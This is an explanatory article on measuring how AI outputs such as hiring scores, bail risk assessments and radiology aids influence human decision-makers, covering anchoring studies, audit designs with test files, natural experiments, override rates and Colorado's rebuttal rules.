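Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

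Anchoring seems to affect legal professionals too. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested whether random numbers affect sentencing. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes two of the experiments, which used a fictitious case about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation. In one experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read that the demand was a random number. In the other, junior lawyers produced the number themselves by throwing dice that the researchers had loaded. In both experiments, people who saw the higher number gave longer sentences.

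Seventy-nine percent of the junior lawyers said the number was irrelevant to their decision. So asking recruiters whether a tool influenced them is a poor substitute for testing whether it did.

Psychologists disagree about how a number can influence someone who rejects it. One explanation is that considering the number brings matching evidence to mind. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found that incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high demand than after a low one. Similarly, a low AI score might make a recruiter notice gaps in an applicant's work history. The other main explanation is that people start from the number and adjust too little. The results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, fit this second explanation better. Under either explanation, deciding that a score is wrong does not remove its effect.

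### How well the findings replicate

Anchoring is one of the more reliable findings in psychology, but experiments with random numbers are among the weaker evidence for it. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues asked 36 separate samples of people four anchoring questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. High anchors led to significantly higher estimates than low ones on every question in every sample. The average differences ranged from 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, larger than in the original study. However, the researchers supplied these anchors as information instead of drawing them at random.

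*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remained large after correction for publication bias (the tendency of journals to favour positive results). The effect was smaller or absent when the number people saw was random. In *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021) tried twice to replicate anchoring with numbers shown too briefly for people to notice, and failed both times.

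The doubts about random numbers matter less for AI tools, because a recruiter has some reason to think a score is informative. The metastudy found that anchors had less effect when they were less informative about the answer. A credible tool should therefore influence decisions more than a wheel of fortune would, but some of that influence would be reasonable.

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 studies of legal decisions. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without one, with some signs of publication bias. A likely reason for the gap is that studies without a control group compare a high anchor with a low one, which is a bigger change than adding an anchor where there was none.

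### Hiding an output and altering it

Altering a tool's output can reveal influence that hiding it would miss. Suppose that an employer shows recruiters the same test file with different AI scores and asks them to rate the applicant out of 100. (The numbers are invented.)

| AI score shown with the file | Median rating by recruiters |
|---|---|
| None | 61 |
| 62 (the tool's real score) | 61 |
| 40 (altered) | 55 |
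| 80 (altered) | 67 |

A withholding trial on files like this one would find no influence, because the tool and the recruiters already agree. The altered scores show that recruiters would move towards the tool if it disagreed with them.

An employer can hide the output to learn what would change if it switched the tool off, or alter the output to learn what would happen if the tool were wrong or biased, or if the vendor released a new version that scored people differently. The two measured effects can differ a lot. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the tool strongly biased towards White candidates shifted choices for low-status jobs by 43 points compared with no output, but by 71 points compared with the tool strongly biased the other way.

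The table also shows how a recruiter can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Suppose the employer interviews everyone the recruiter rates at 70 or above. A recruiter who sees a score of 80 and gives a rating of 67 turns the applicant down, against the tool's advice. The score still raised the rating by 6 points, even though the employer might cite the override as a sign of independent judgment. Those 6 points could matter later, for example if the employer keeps a reserve list in order of rating.

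In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found large anchoring effects on judgments of risk but no difference in the choice of treatment. An employer should therefore record both the rating and the final decision.

### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, developed a way to put a number on the effect. Their anchoring index is the difference between the median judgments of two groups, divided by the difference between the anchors they saw. In the example, recruiters give a median rating of 55 when the score is 40 and 67 when it is 80, so the index is

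(67 − 55) / (80 − 40) = 12/40 = 0.30.

An index of 0 means the score has no effect on the typical rating, and an index of 1 means ratings move as far as the score does. Unlike the weight of advice, the index doesn't require anyone to record a first judgment, so recruiters can see the score from the start, as they would in ordinary work.

The wheel experiment gives an index of 20/55, or 0.36. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, report that judges gave sentences almost 8 months longer when a computer science student playing the prosecutor demanded 34 months than when the student demanded 12, which gives an index of about 0.35. Jacowitz and Kahneman's participants gave a median estimate of 300 miles for the length of the Mississippi after considering whether it was longer than 70 miles, and 1,500 miles after considering whether it was longer than 2,000, which gives 0.62. The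 index varies a lot with the question, so a value from one task is a poor predictor of the value for another.

An employer can use the index to predict the effect of a change in the tool. If an update raised every score by 10 points and the index is 0.30, the predicted rise in recruiters' ratings is about 3 points. This assumes that small changes in the score have the same proportional effect as large ones. That may not be true, since the metastudy found larger effects with more extreme anchors. An employer should therefore report which scores it used along with the index.

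The index also describes groups better than it describes individuals. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 50,000 estimates and found that most tasks are very unreliable measures of an individual's susceptibility. An employer that used the index to identify its most suggestible recruiters would be picking them mostly by chance.

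### Automation bias and sensible deference

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Anchoring is broader in that it can shift a judgment even when the person rejects the recommendation or when the recommendation is right.

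Neither term covers sensible deference, which means giving a tool's output the weight that its accuracy deserves. If a recruiter and a tool are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best rating is the average of their judgments, which would give the recruiter an index of 0.50. An index of 0.30 could therefore mean that recruiters trust a good tool too little or a bad one too much. Researchers can help to distinguish these two cases by showing people output that is known to be wrong, on files that contain enough evidence to correct it.

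*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured anchoring in 27 radiologists this way. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten AI ratings were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

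| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: AI right → AI wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI → false alarm from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but it fully protected readers only in the brain-scan study, where each percentage is based on only 30 readings. The drops are also not directly comparable, because the mammogram study compares wrong output with correct output, while the brain-scan study compares wrong output with no output. The mammogram drops therefore include any help that readers got from correct ratings.

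The mammogram result also partly measures trust that the researchers had created, because someone who has just seen ten correct ratings in a row has reason to expect an eleventh. But radiologists are supposed to examine the image, and even very experienced ones fell from about four in five correct to fewer than half.

The measured influence also depends on how researchers count errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiology residents, counts any response that matches the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias, even if the resident would have made the same mistake alone.

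*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter count. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. They counted only cases in which the expert was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the expert's second answer was wrong too. An estimate was right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test. These cases made up 7% of all estimates made with AI.

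This 7% looks small next to the mammogram results partly because the denominator includes many estimates where this error was impossible, either because the AI was right or because the expert had already been wrong. For example, if the expert started out right and the AI was wrong in 20% of cases, then experts gave up a correct answer in 35% of those cases. However, some experts would have changed their answers after two weeks even without AI, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without it.

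Rosbach and colleagues also estimated that the AI's figure influenced the second answer nearly as much as the expert's own first answer did. But the AI's figures were real predictions and often close to the truth, so an expert who looked more carefully the second time would have moved towards them anyway. Assigning the AI's figure at random avoids this problem, because a random figure is unrelated to what the image shows.

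People's stated reasons for changing their minds offer some further evidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed a mammogram rating after seeing AI output sometimes said it had drawn their attention to something they had missed. About as often, they said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason they gave. Looking at the image again is closer to sensible use of the tool than trust alone. These explanations deserve caution, though, because many of the junior lawyers called the dice irrelevant.

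### An audit with test files

An employer should not show altered scores for real applicants, because someone with a true score of 80 could lose an interval of opportunity, or the interview itself, to a false 40. It can use test files instead:

1. Write applications for invented people, or adapt old ones so thoroughly that they no longer describe anyone. Include plenty of borderline cases, where a score is most likely to change the decision.
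2. Ask a separate group of recruiters to rate the files without a score. Jacowitz and Kahneman set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of such ratings, which keeps both numbers believable.
3. Randomly choose which recruiters see the low score and which see the high score for each file. Each recruiter should see a file only once, and should see high scores on some files and low scores on others.
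4. Alter everything that goes with the score. A score of 40 beside a paragraph praising the applicant would make recruiters suspicious.
5. Include other test files with the tool's real scores, so that recruiters don't conclude that the tool has broken.
6. Record each rating and each decision to invite or reject, then calculate the index and the difference in invitation rates.
7. Tell recruiters afterwards which scores were false, and delete those scores from any data that the employer uses to run or train the tool.

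The audit needs fewer cases than a withholding trial because a rating carries more information than a yes-or-no decision. Suppose that ratings of a file vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. Treating the medians as averages for simplicity, the number of ratings needed with each score for 80% power is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 15² / 12² ≈ 25.

One hundred independent ratings for each score would be enough to detect the 12-point difference, but not to measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the index would run from about 0.20 to 0.40.

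Recruiters may behave differently if they know the files are invented. An employer can reduce this problem by telling staff in advance that it sometimes mixes test files into their work, without saying when. The employer must then have software remove each test file before the file can take a real applicant's place on a shortlist. A separate practice session is safer but less realistic.

The same procedure works for recommendations without a number. The employer shows "interview" to some recruiters and "do not interview" to others, and compares how many in each group invite the applicant. The employer can also change who appears to have given the advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, notes that human and AI advice often differ in content. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers have to keep the advice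 the same and change only the label. If a score of 80 moves recruiters equally whether the label says "AI" or "colleague", the employer's problem is anchoring in general rather than trust in AI.

### Changing the order and timing of advice

The most popular remedy for anchoring is to have people make a judgment before they see the AI's output. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, regardless of whether it was right, and the extra step did not make them slower. Judging first therefore reduced the AI's influence without making the radiologists better at telling good advice from bad.

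One reason may be that a first judgment is itself an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which is 40,320. The median answer was 2,250, but it fell to 512 when the same numbers ran from 1 to 8, presumably because students worked out the first few steps and adjusted from there. A recruiter who starts with a hasty rating may likewise stick too closely to it.

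There is better evidence that giving people more time reduces anchoring itself. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues varied how long people had to predict students' performance with help from AI. People with less time adjusted less from the AI's prediction. A second experiment tested a way of allocating time, because extra seconds should help most where the AI is most likely to be wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure also led pathology experts to give more weight to the AI's figure. They did not abandon correct answers more often under time pressure, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study of consumer prices in which time pressure made no difference to anchoring, so the benefit of more time may depend on the task.

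A pause after the recruiter sees the output seems to do little. In the metastudy, a page break between the anchor and the estimate had little or no effect. Delaying the output itself is more promising in principle, because the recruiter can read the application without a score in mind, but this works only if the recruiter uses the delay to read.

Warnings are easy to give but unreliable. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) studied whether forewarning people helps them adjust further. Of two later replications, one failed and the other had mixed results. Brewer and colleagues found that holding doctors accountable did not reduce their anchoring. However, the metastudy found that debiasing reduced the effect, so some forms of instruction may work better than a simple warning.

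An employer can test any of these remedies by running the audit with and without it. Suppose asking for a first rating lowers the index from 0.30 to 0.20. A score that is 20 points too high then raises the recruiter's rating by 4 points instead of 6. But when the score is right and the recruiter's rating would otherwise be 20 points too low, the tool corrects only 4 points of the error instead of 6. Whether the remedy improves decisions depends on how often each situation occurs, so the employer needs to know how accurate the tool is before trying to reduce its influence on recruiters.

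## Using existing records when no experiment is possible

A regulator looking into last year's decisions can't run a trial, and an employer's managers may refuse to hide recommendations or plant test files. What they can do is search the records for a natural experiment, meaning an event that changed what people saw of the AI output for reasons unrelated to the cases themselves. Four kinds of event are useful:

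| Event | What to compare | Assumption | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output changes at a score cut-off | Cases just above and just below it | Nothing else changes at the cut-off | Facts that predate the score, such as years of experience, should not jump there |
| Offices get the tool on different dates | Offices that have it and offices still waiting | Both would otherwise have changed in parallel | Their trends before the tool arrived |
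| The tool fails or shows wrong scores | Affected and unaffected cases of the same kind | The failure is unrelated to the cases | Workload and types of case in the two groups |
| Chance assigns cases to people who follow the tool more or less | Similar cases decided by different people | The people differ only in how they use the tool | The same people's decisions without the tool |

### A jump at a cut-off

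Suppose the hiring tool scores applicants out of 100 and recommends an interview to the recruiter for anyone with at least 70. Applicants with 69 and 70 are nearly identical on paper, but their recommendations are opposite. If the share of applicants invited rises smoothly with the score and then jumps at 70, the recommendation probably caused the jump. Statisticians call this design a regression discontinuity. They fit a line to the decisions on each side of the cut-off and measure the gap where the lines meet it. If the lower line reaches 45% at a score of 70 and the upper line starts at 60%, the gap is 15 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

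A 15-point jump is compatible with the 6-point average in the hiring example. Applicants near the cut-off are close cases, so a recommendation can change the decision more easily. The jump is also the difference between a favourable recommendation and an unfavourable one, while the 6-point average is the difference between a recommendation and none.

According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter entry on research designs, judges in Kentucky's bail courts saw risk scores but no recommendations before June 2011. They then also received recommendations, but only in cases with scores below a sharp cut-off. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. If judges would otherwise have been lenient in 40% of those cases, the recommendations would have raised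 that share to between 52% and 56%.

The comparison is between a score with a recommendation and a score alone. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions did not. Albright's explanation is that a lenient recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. A recruiter might likewise feel safer inviting an unusual applicant whom the tool has recommended. An AI output can therefore influence a decision without giving the person new information.

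Kentucky's records from before June 2011, when no recommendation existed, can also show whether decisions already jumped at the same score. If they did, something other than the recommendation must have changed at that score. An employer without such records can look for jumps at scores where the tool's recommendation stays the same, such as 60 and 80. It should also count applications on each side of the cut-off. If 12 applicants scored 69 and 60 applicants scored 70, someone may have been raising favoured applicants' scores to reach the cut-off.

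The main weakness of the design is that it measures influence only near the cut-off. The 15 points may not apply to an applicant with a score of 95, whom the recruiter would probably have invited anyway.

### A rollout, and effects that fade

Suppose an employer's London office gets the tool in March and its Leeds office gets it in June. Between February and April, agreement with the tool rises from 84% to 91% in London and from 84% to 85% in Leeds, where recruiters can't yet see its recommendations. The estimated influence is

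(91 − 84) − (85 − 84) = 6 percentage points.

Subtracting the change in Leeds removes anything that affected both offices, such as a stronger set of applicants in spring. Statisticians call this estimate a difference-in-differences because it compares two changes.

When a reform reaches every office at once, researchers have no unchanged office for comparison, so they must rely more heavily on the assumption that nothing else changed at the same time. A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied its effects using more than a million criminal cases. In the months after the change, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). More than half of that rise had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Researchers who stopped measuring after the first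 few months would have reported more than twice the influence that remained in early 2016.

The size of the effect also depends on which outcome one measures. The abstract of Stevenson's article, reproduced in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), describes a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in releases before trial. One likely reason is that some of the people judges newly released without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home.

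In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found a similar pattern in Virginia sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but appeared to use the scores less over time. In the 2024 version, they add that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that the judges were pursuing goals other than those built into the algorithm. Riley (2024) cites evidence that bail tools often have negligible effects on jailing, and that any reduction can start to fade within months.

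Fading can also distort a staggered comparison. Suppose by July agreement in London has slipped from 91% to 88%, while agreement in Leeds has risen from 85% to 91% when the tool arrived there. Using London as the comparison gives an estimated effect of 6 − (−3) = 9 points for Leeds, although agreement there rose by only 6. The employer should compare Leeds with an office that has not yet received the tool, and report the effect by month.

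### Wrong scores and outages

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also flagged the riskiest cases as "mandatory", meaning a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that faulty database queries had been feeding zeros into the model, which made some scores wrong.

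De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Workers investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, probably because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow. But after recalculating the scores correctly, the researchers found that workers investigated 71% of cases that met the criteria for a flag, up from 58% before the tool. That rise reflects the combined effect of the tool and the approval rule, so it doesn't show the effect of the score alone.

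The errors allow two further comparisons, which answer different questions. One takes cases with the same displayed score and asks whether workers treated them differently when the score was wrong:

- Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others.
- Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those that the tool had flagged by mistake.

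Workers evidently used information the scores missed. But these figures do not measure the tool's influence, because they don't show how many of the wrongly flagged cases workers would have investigated without a flag.

Measuring influence requires comparing cases that have the same correct score but different displayed scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues made this comparison for cases that should have been flagged. Workers investigated these cases at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for the risk of removal from home was more than 12 points too low. Taken at face value, this result means that the displayed score had little influence in these cases.

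This is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58% to 71%. Perhaps the tool's arrival led workers to examine the county's records more carefully in every case. Or the errors may have been partly related to the decisions. Some scores differed on recalculation because information about the adults had changed as the case developed, for instance when someone else turned out to be the suspected perpetrator. If investigations uncovered some of that information, deciding to investigate could have raised the recalculated score, making workers look better than they were at spotting scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

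A good test would be to calculate the wrong scores the fault would have produced before August 2016, when workers couldn't see any scores. If those scores still predicted workers' decisions, the errors would not be a fair experiment. The researchers couldn't run this test because nobody could reproduce the fault for earlier cases.

The result may also not apply to newer staff, because the workers studied could look up the original records and had learned to make decisions before the tool existed.

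An outage is simpler to analyse, because it resembles a short withholding trial. The employer runs the tool on the affected applications afterwards and calculates how often the recruiter agreed with recommendations that nobody had seen. But outages are usually brief, so the estimate is often imprecise. If one covered 60 of the 1,000 applications and agreement was 84% during the outage and 90% otherwise, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 15 points. Outages may also happen on busy days, when recruiters are rushing, so the employer should compare the affected applications with others from equally busy days.

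### Cases assigned by chance

Many courts and offices assign cases by rotation, which gives each person a similar mix. If two recruiters then differ in how often they follow the tool, the applicants are unlikely to be the reason. But the recruiters may differ in other ways, and one of them may simply share the tool's taste in applicants. Suppose that two recruiters split the 1,000 applications equally:

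| | Agreement without recommendations | Agreement with recommendations | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter A | 92% | 95% | 3 points |
| Recruiter B | 76% | 85% | 9 points |
| Both | 84% | 90% | 6 points |

The tool has three times as much influence on Recruiter B as on Recruiter A, although someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that it influences Recruiter A more. Chance assignment makes the recruiters' cases comparable, but measuring the tool's influence also requires decisions that each recruiter made without it.

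People can also differ in how well they override a tool's advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared bail judges with the algorithm in cases where the judges overrode it. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These results measure the quality of overrides, and a judge who overrides badly may still follow the tool in many other cases.

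The same person can follow a tool more at some times than at others. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova and colleagues (2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The pattern of agreement alone can't show whether the tool had more influence before elections or the judges became harsher towards risky defendants for their own reasons and so agreed with the tool more often.

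### What an override rate shows

Organisations rarely offer any of these comparisons as proof that people make their own decisions. They are more likely to cite the override rate, the share of cases in which the decision-maker departs from the AI output. In the hiring example it is 10%, and that figure is compatible with almost any amount of influence:

| | Disagreements without the recommendation | Overrides with it | Net decisions moved to the tool's advice |
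|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 100 | 100 (the same ones) | 0 |
| Hiring example | 160 | 100 | 60 |
| Large influence | 500 | 100 | 400 |

A high override rate doesn't prove that workers decide independently of a tool. Allegheny's workers declined to investigate 34% of flagged cases, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. But introducing the tool still appears to have changed which families they investigated.

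Override rates are more informative when an employer tracks them over time. If the rate falls from 10% to 4% while the tool, the jobs and the mix of applicants stay the same, recruiters probably defer to the tool more, or have learned to judge applicants as it does. Breaking the rate down by group can also reveal a problem that isn't visible in the overall rate. Riley suggests that judges' overrides may more often favour white defendants and count against Black and Latino ones.

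### Review times, access logs and people's own accounts

Review times are most useful when they are very short. A recruiter who decides nine seconds after opening a four-page application has not read it. But a recruiter who takes ten minutes could be reading carefully, making a phone call or searching for reasons to support the AI's recommendation. Even careful reading doesn't rule out influence, because the recommendation can affect what the recruiter looks for.

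Access logs can show whether a recruiter entered a decision before opening the AI system's recommendation. If the recruiter never opened it, it can't have influenced that decision directly, but habits learned from earlier recommendations might have.

Comparing cases where the recruiter opened the recommendation with cases where the recruiter didn't can mislead an employer, because recruiters may look only when they are unsure. They might then agree with the recommendation in 70% of the cases where they opened it and 95% of the rest, so reading it would seem to make them less likely to agree.

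Reviewers' own accounts are the weakest evidence of what caused a decision, because people can sincerely deny an influence that an experiment would detect. Many of the lawyers who threw loaded dice denied that the dice had influenced them. A written justification can still show what the recruiter knew. If it mentions a portfolio that the tool never processed, the recruiter looked at something besides the output. A recruiter whose justifications often repeat the tool's wording may not have looked at much else.

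### The evidence Colorado accepts

Colorado's rules presume that an output the employer reviewed influenced the decision, and list evidence that can rebut this. Each item establishes something real about the review, but not what the recruiter would have decided without the output:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review of substantial other information | The recruiter had another basis for the decision | Whether the recommendation affected how the recruiter weighed that information |
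| Enough time | A proper review was possible | Whether the recruiter carried one out |
| Authority to review independently | The recruiter had the standing to form a separate view | Whether the recruiter would have reached a different one without the output |
| A decision against the output | The recruiter did not follow the recommendation in this case | Whether it shifted the recruiter's rating, or provoked the opposite decision |

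In the hiring example, a conscientious recruiter could satisfy the first three rows in all 1,000 cases, and the recommendations would still have changed at least 60 decisions. The evidence is more informative when it is missing, because a recruiter with no time and no other information has little to go on except the system's output.

Crenshaw objected to inferring influence from agreement and wanted the state to rely instead on the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent review. But those factors can't distinguish decisions that would have matched the tool's output anyway from decisions that matched because of the tool.

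According to Crenshaw, the October draft also accepted consistently applied hard cut-offs as rebuttal evidence. Such cut-offs can settle individual cases. If a hospital rejects every applicant without a nursing licence, a recommendation can't have changed the result for an unlicensed applicant. The hospital needs records showing that it applies the rule to everyone, including unlicensed applicants whom the tool recommended.

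### Records to keep from the first day

Staney writes that most hiring teams have never written down what their human review consists of. The August draft by the Colorado Department of Law listed records for employers to keep when a rejected applicant obtains a human review. They include the reviewer's identity and training, timestamps, the evidence available, the result and a written justification. Such records help to show that a review was genuine. To estimate influence later, an employer also needs to know what would have appeared on the screen in other circumstances, and why it appeared in some cases and not in others:

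| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The exact output shown, with the tool's version and the inputs as they stood at the time | Finding wrong scores and recalculating the correct ones |
| Outputs that the tool computed but nobody saw | Calculating agreement without the recommendation |
| The unrounded score, every cut-off and the date of any change | Looking for a jump in decisions |
| The date each person got the tool, and other changes around that time | Comparing early and late users |
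| How each case reached its decision-maker, including swaps between colleagues | Checking that chance assigned the cases |
| When the recruiter opened the application and the recommendation, and when the recruiter entered or changed a decision | Finding judgments that came before the output |
| The recruiter's rating as well as the final decision | Detecting influence that did not change the result |

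The most valuable records come from the weeks before anyone sees the tool's output. During that time, an employer can run the tool and store its recommendations while recruiters decide as usual. This gives a baseline agreement rate from people who have not yet learned what the tool tends to recommend. If the employer missed that chance, it can run the tool on old applications instead, as long as it kept them in their original form. It should leave out any that the vendor used to train the tool. If the tool was trained to imitate those decisions, its recommendations will match them unusually often, which raises the baseline and makes the tool's later influence look too small.

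## Filtering, ranking and summarising before a person decides

The trials and records described so far cover only the 1,000 applications that reach the recruiter after the tool's filter has removed 3,000 others. Filtering, ranking and summarising are preparatory steps, which happen before the final decision and determine what the decision-maker sees. Someone who measures only how the recruiter responds to recommendations will miss the influence of these steps.

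### Measuring a filter

An employer can measure a filter's influence by letting some of the removed applications through. It picks 300 of the 3,000 at random and mixes them, unmarked, with the 1,000 that passed. Suppose the recruiter invites 24 of the 300, or 8%. If the same rate applies to all 3,000, the filter changed about 240 outcomes. The standard error is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 300) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points,

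so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 150 to 330 people. Even the lower figure is more than twice the net change of 60 that came from the recommendation.

This trial also avoids a problem with agreement rates, which show only net changes. Everyone the filter removes is rejected automatically, so the employer already knows one of the two potential decisions for each of them. Each of the 24 invitations is therefore a changed decision, and no changes in the other direction can cancel them out.

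The figure of 240 depends on two details of the comparison condition. First, the 300 applications look like the others only if they also come with recommendations. If the tool advises against most of these applicants, the 8% reflects what would happen if the employer removed the filter but kept the recommendations. Removing both might lead to more invitations. Second, the recruiter in the trial reads 1,300 applications, not 4,000, and someone with three times as much to read might skim and invite fewer people. An employer that would otherwise use a simple rule, such as a minimum number of years of experience, should compare the filter with that rule.

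### When interview places are fixed

So far the recruiter could invite any number of people. Suppose instead that there are exactly 200 interview places. Each extra applicant who gets a place takes it from someone else, so the filter affects who gets an interview but not how many people do.

In the trial, the 300 applicants would take 24 places and the other 1,000 would take 176, which is a rate of 17.6%. The employer can't just multiply the 24 by ten, because 3,000 extra applicants would also compete with one another. If an applicant whom the filter removed always has 45% of the chance of one who passed (8% divided by 17.6%), then without the filter the 3,000 would take

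200 × (3,000 × 0.45) / (3,000 × 0.45 + 1,000) ≈ 115 places.

The filter takes interviews away from 115 people and gives them to 115 others. This changes 230 outcomes, but an employer that only counted interviews would see no effect.

The assumption about relative chances may be wrong, so it is safer to have the recruiter rate every application in the trial. The employer then counts each of the 300 ratings ten times, to represent the full 3,000, and sees who would be in the top 200.

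### Total, direct and indirect effects

Some preparatory steps influence a decision by more than one route. Suppose the tool also summarises each application and bases its recommendation on the summary. A poor summary can put the recruiter off, and it can also produce a negative recommendation that puts the recruiter off. If the comparison condition is a summary by a human assistant, the AI summary has three effects:

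- The **total effect** is the change in decisions when the AI summary replaces the human one and the recommendation changes accordingly.
- The **direct effect** is the change when the recruiter reads the AI summary but sees the recommendation that the human summary would have produced.
- The **indirect effect** is the change when the recruiter reads the human summary but sees the recommendation that the AI summary would have produced.

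In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) put these ideas into general notation, following earlier work by Robins and Greenland (1992). Let s be 1 for the AI summary and 0 for the human one, and let R(s) be the recommendation that the tool bases on summary s. Let Y(s, r) be 1 if the recruiter invites the applicant after seeing summary s and recommendation r, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all applicants.

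- Total effect = E[Y(1, R(1))] − E[Y(0, R(0))]
- Natural direct effect = E[Y(1, R(0))] − E[Y(0, R(0))]
- Natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, R(1))] − E[Y(0, R(0))]

Pearl calls these effects "natural" because the recommendation can differ between applicants, as it would in ordinary use. For a "controlled" direct effect, every applicant instead gets the same recommendation.

Suppose the invitation rates are as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

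| | Recommendation based on human summary | Recommendation based on AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter reads human summary | 30% | 26% |
| Recruiter reads AI summary | 27% | 18% |

The total effect is −12 points, the direct effect −3 and the indirect effect −4. The direct and indirect effects add up to −7 rather than −12 because a poor summary and a negative recommendation reinforce each other. A recruiter who sees only one of them may open the full application to check, but may not bother after seeing both.

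*On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) defines the indirect effect so that it and the direct effect add up to the total effect. This version measures the effect of changing the recommendation while the recruiter reads the AI summary, which is 18 − 27 = −9 points. Adding the direct effect of −3 gives the total of −12. Since the indirect effect is −4 or −9 depending on the definition, anyone who reports it should say which definition they used.

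Natural effects are usually hard to measure. As Pearl explains, Robins and Greenland pointed out that researchers would have to test the same people both with and without the treatment. If researchers randomise only the first step, they can estimate the total effect but only a range for the other two, according to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015). Software makes measurement easier because the employer can run the tool on both summaries, store both recommendations and randomly show recruiters one of the four combinations in the table. This would not work if a junior colleague wrote the recommendation, because nobody can assess the same applicant afresh twice.

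A rule on preparatory work has to be applied to the total effect. The EU's test is whether the possible impact on the later assessment is "very low", and losing an interview harms an applicant just as much when the influence was indirect. A provider that reported only the direct effect would disclose 3 of the 12 points. For a filter, it would disclose none of the effect, because the direct effect is measured with the shortlist held fixed, and the shortlist is all that a filter changes.

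Other rules depend on the direct effect. Pearl quotes an American court that tested for discrimination by asking whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same".

### Binns and Veale on multi-stage profiling

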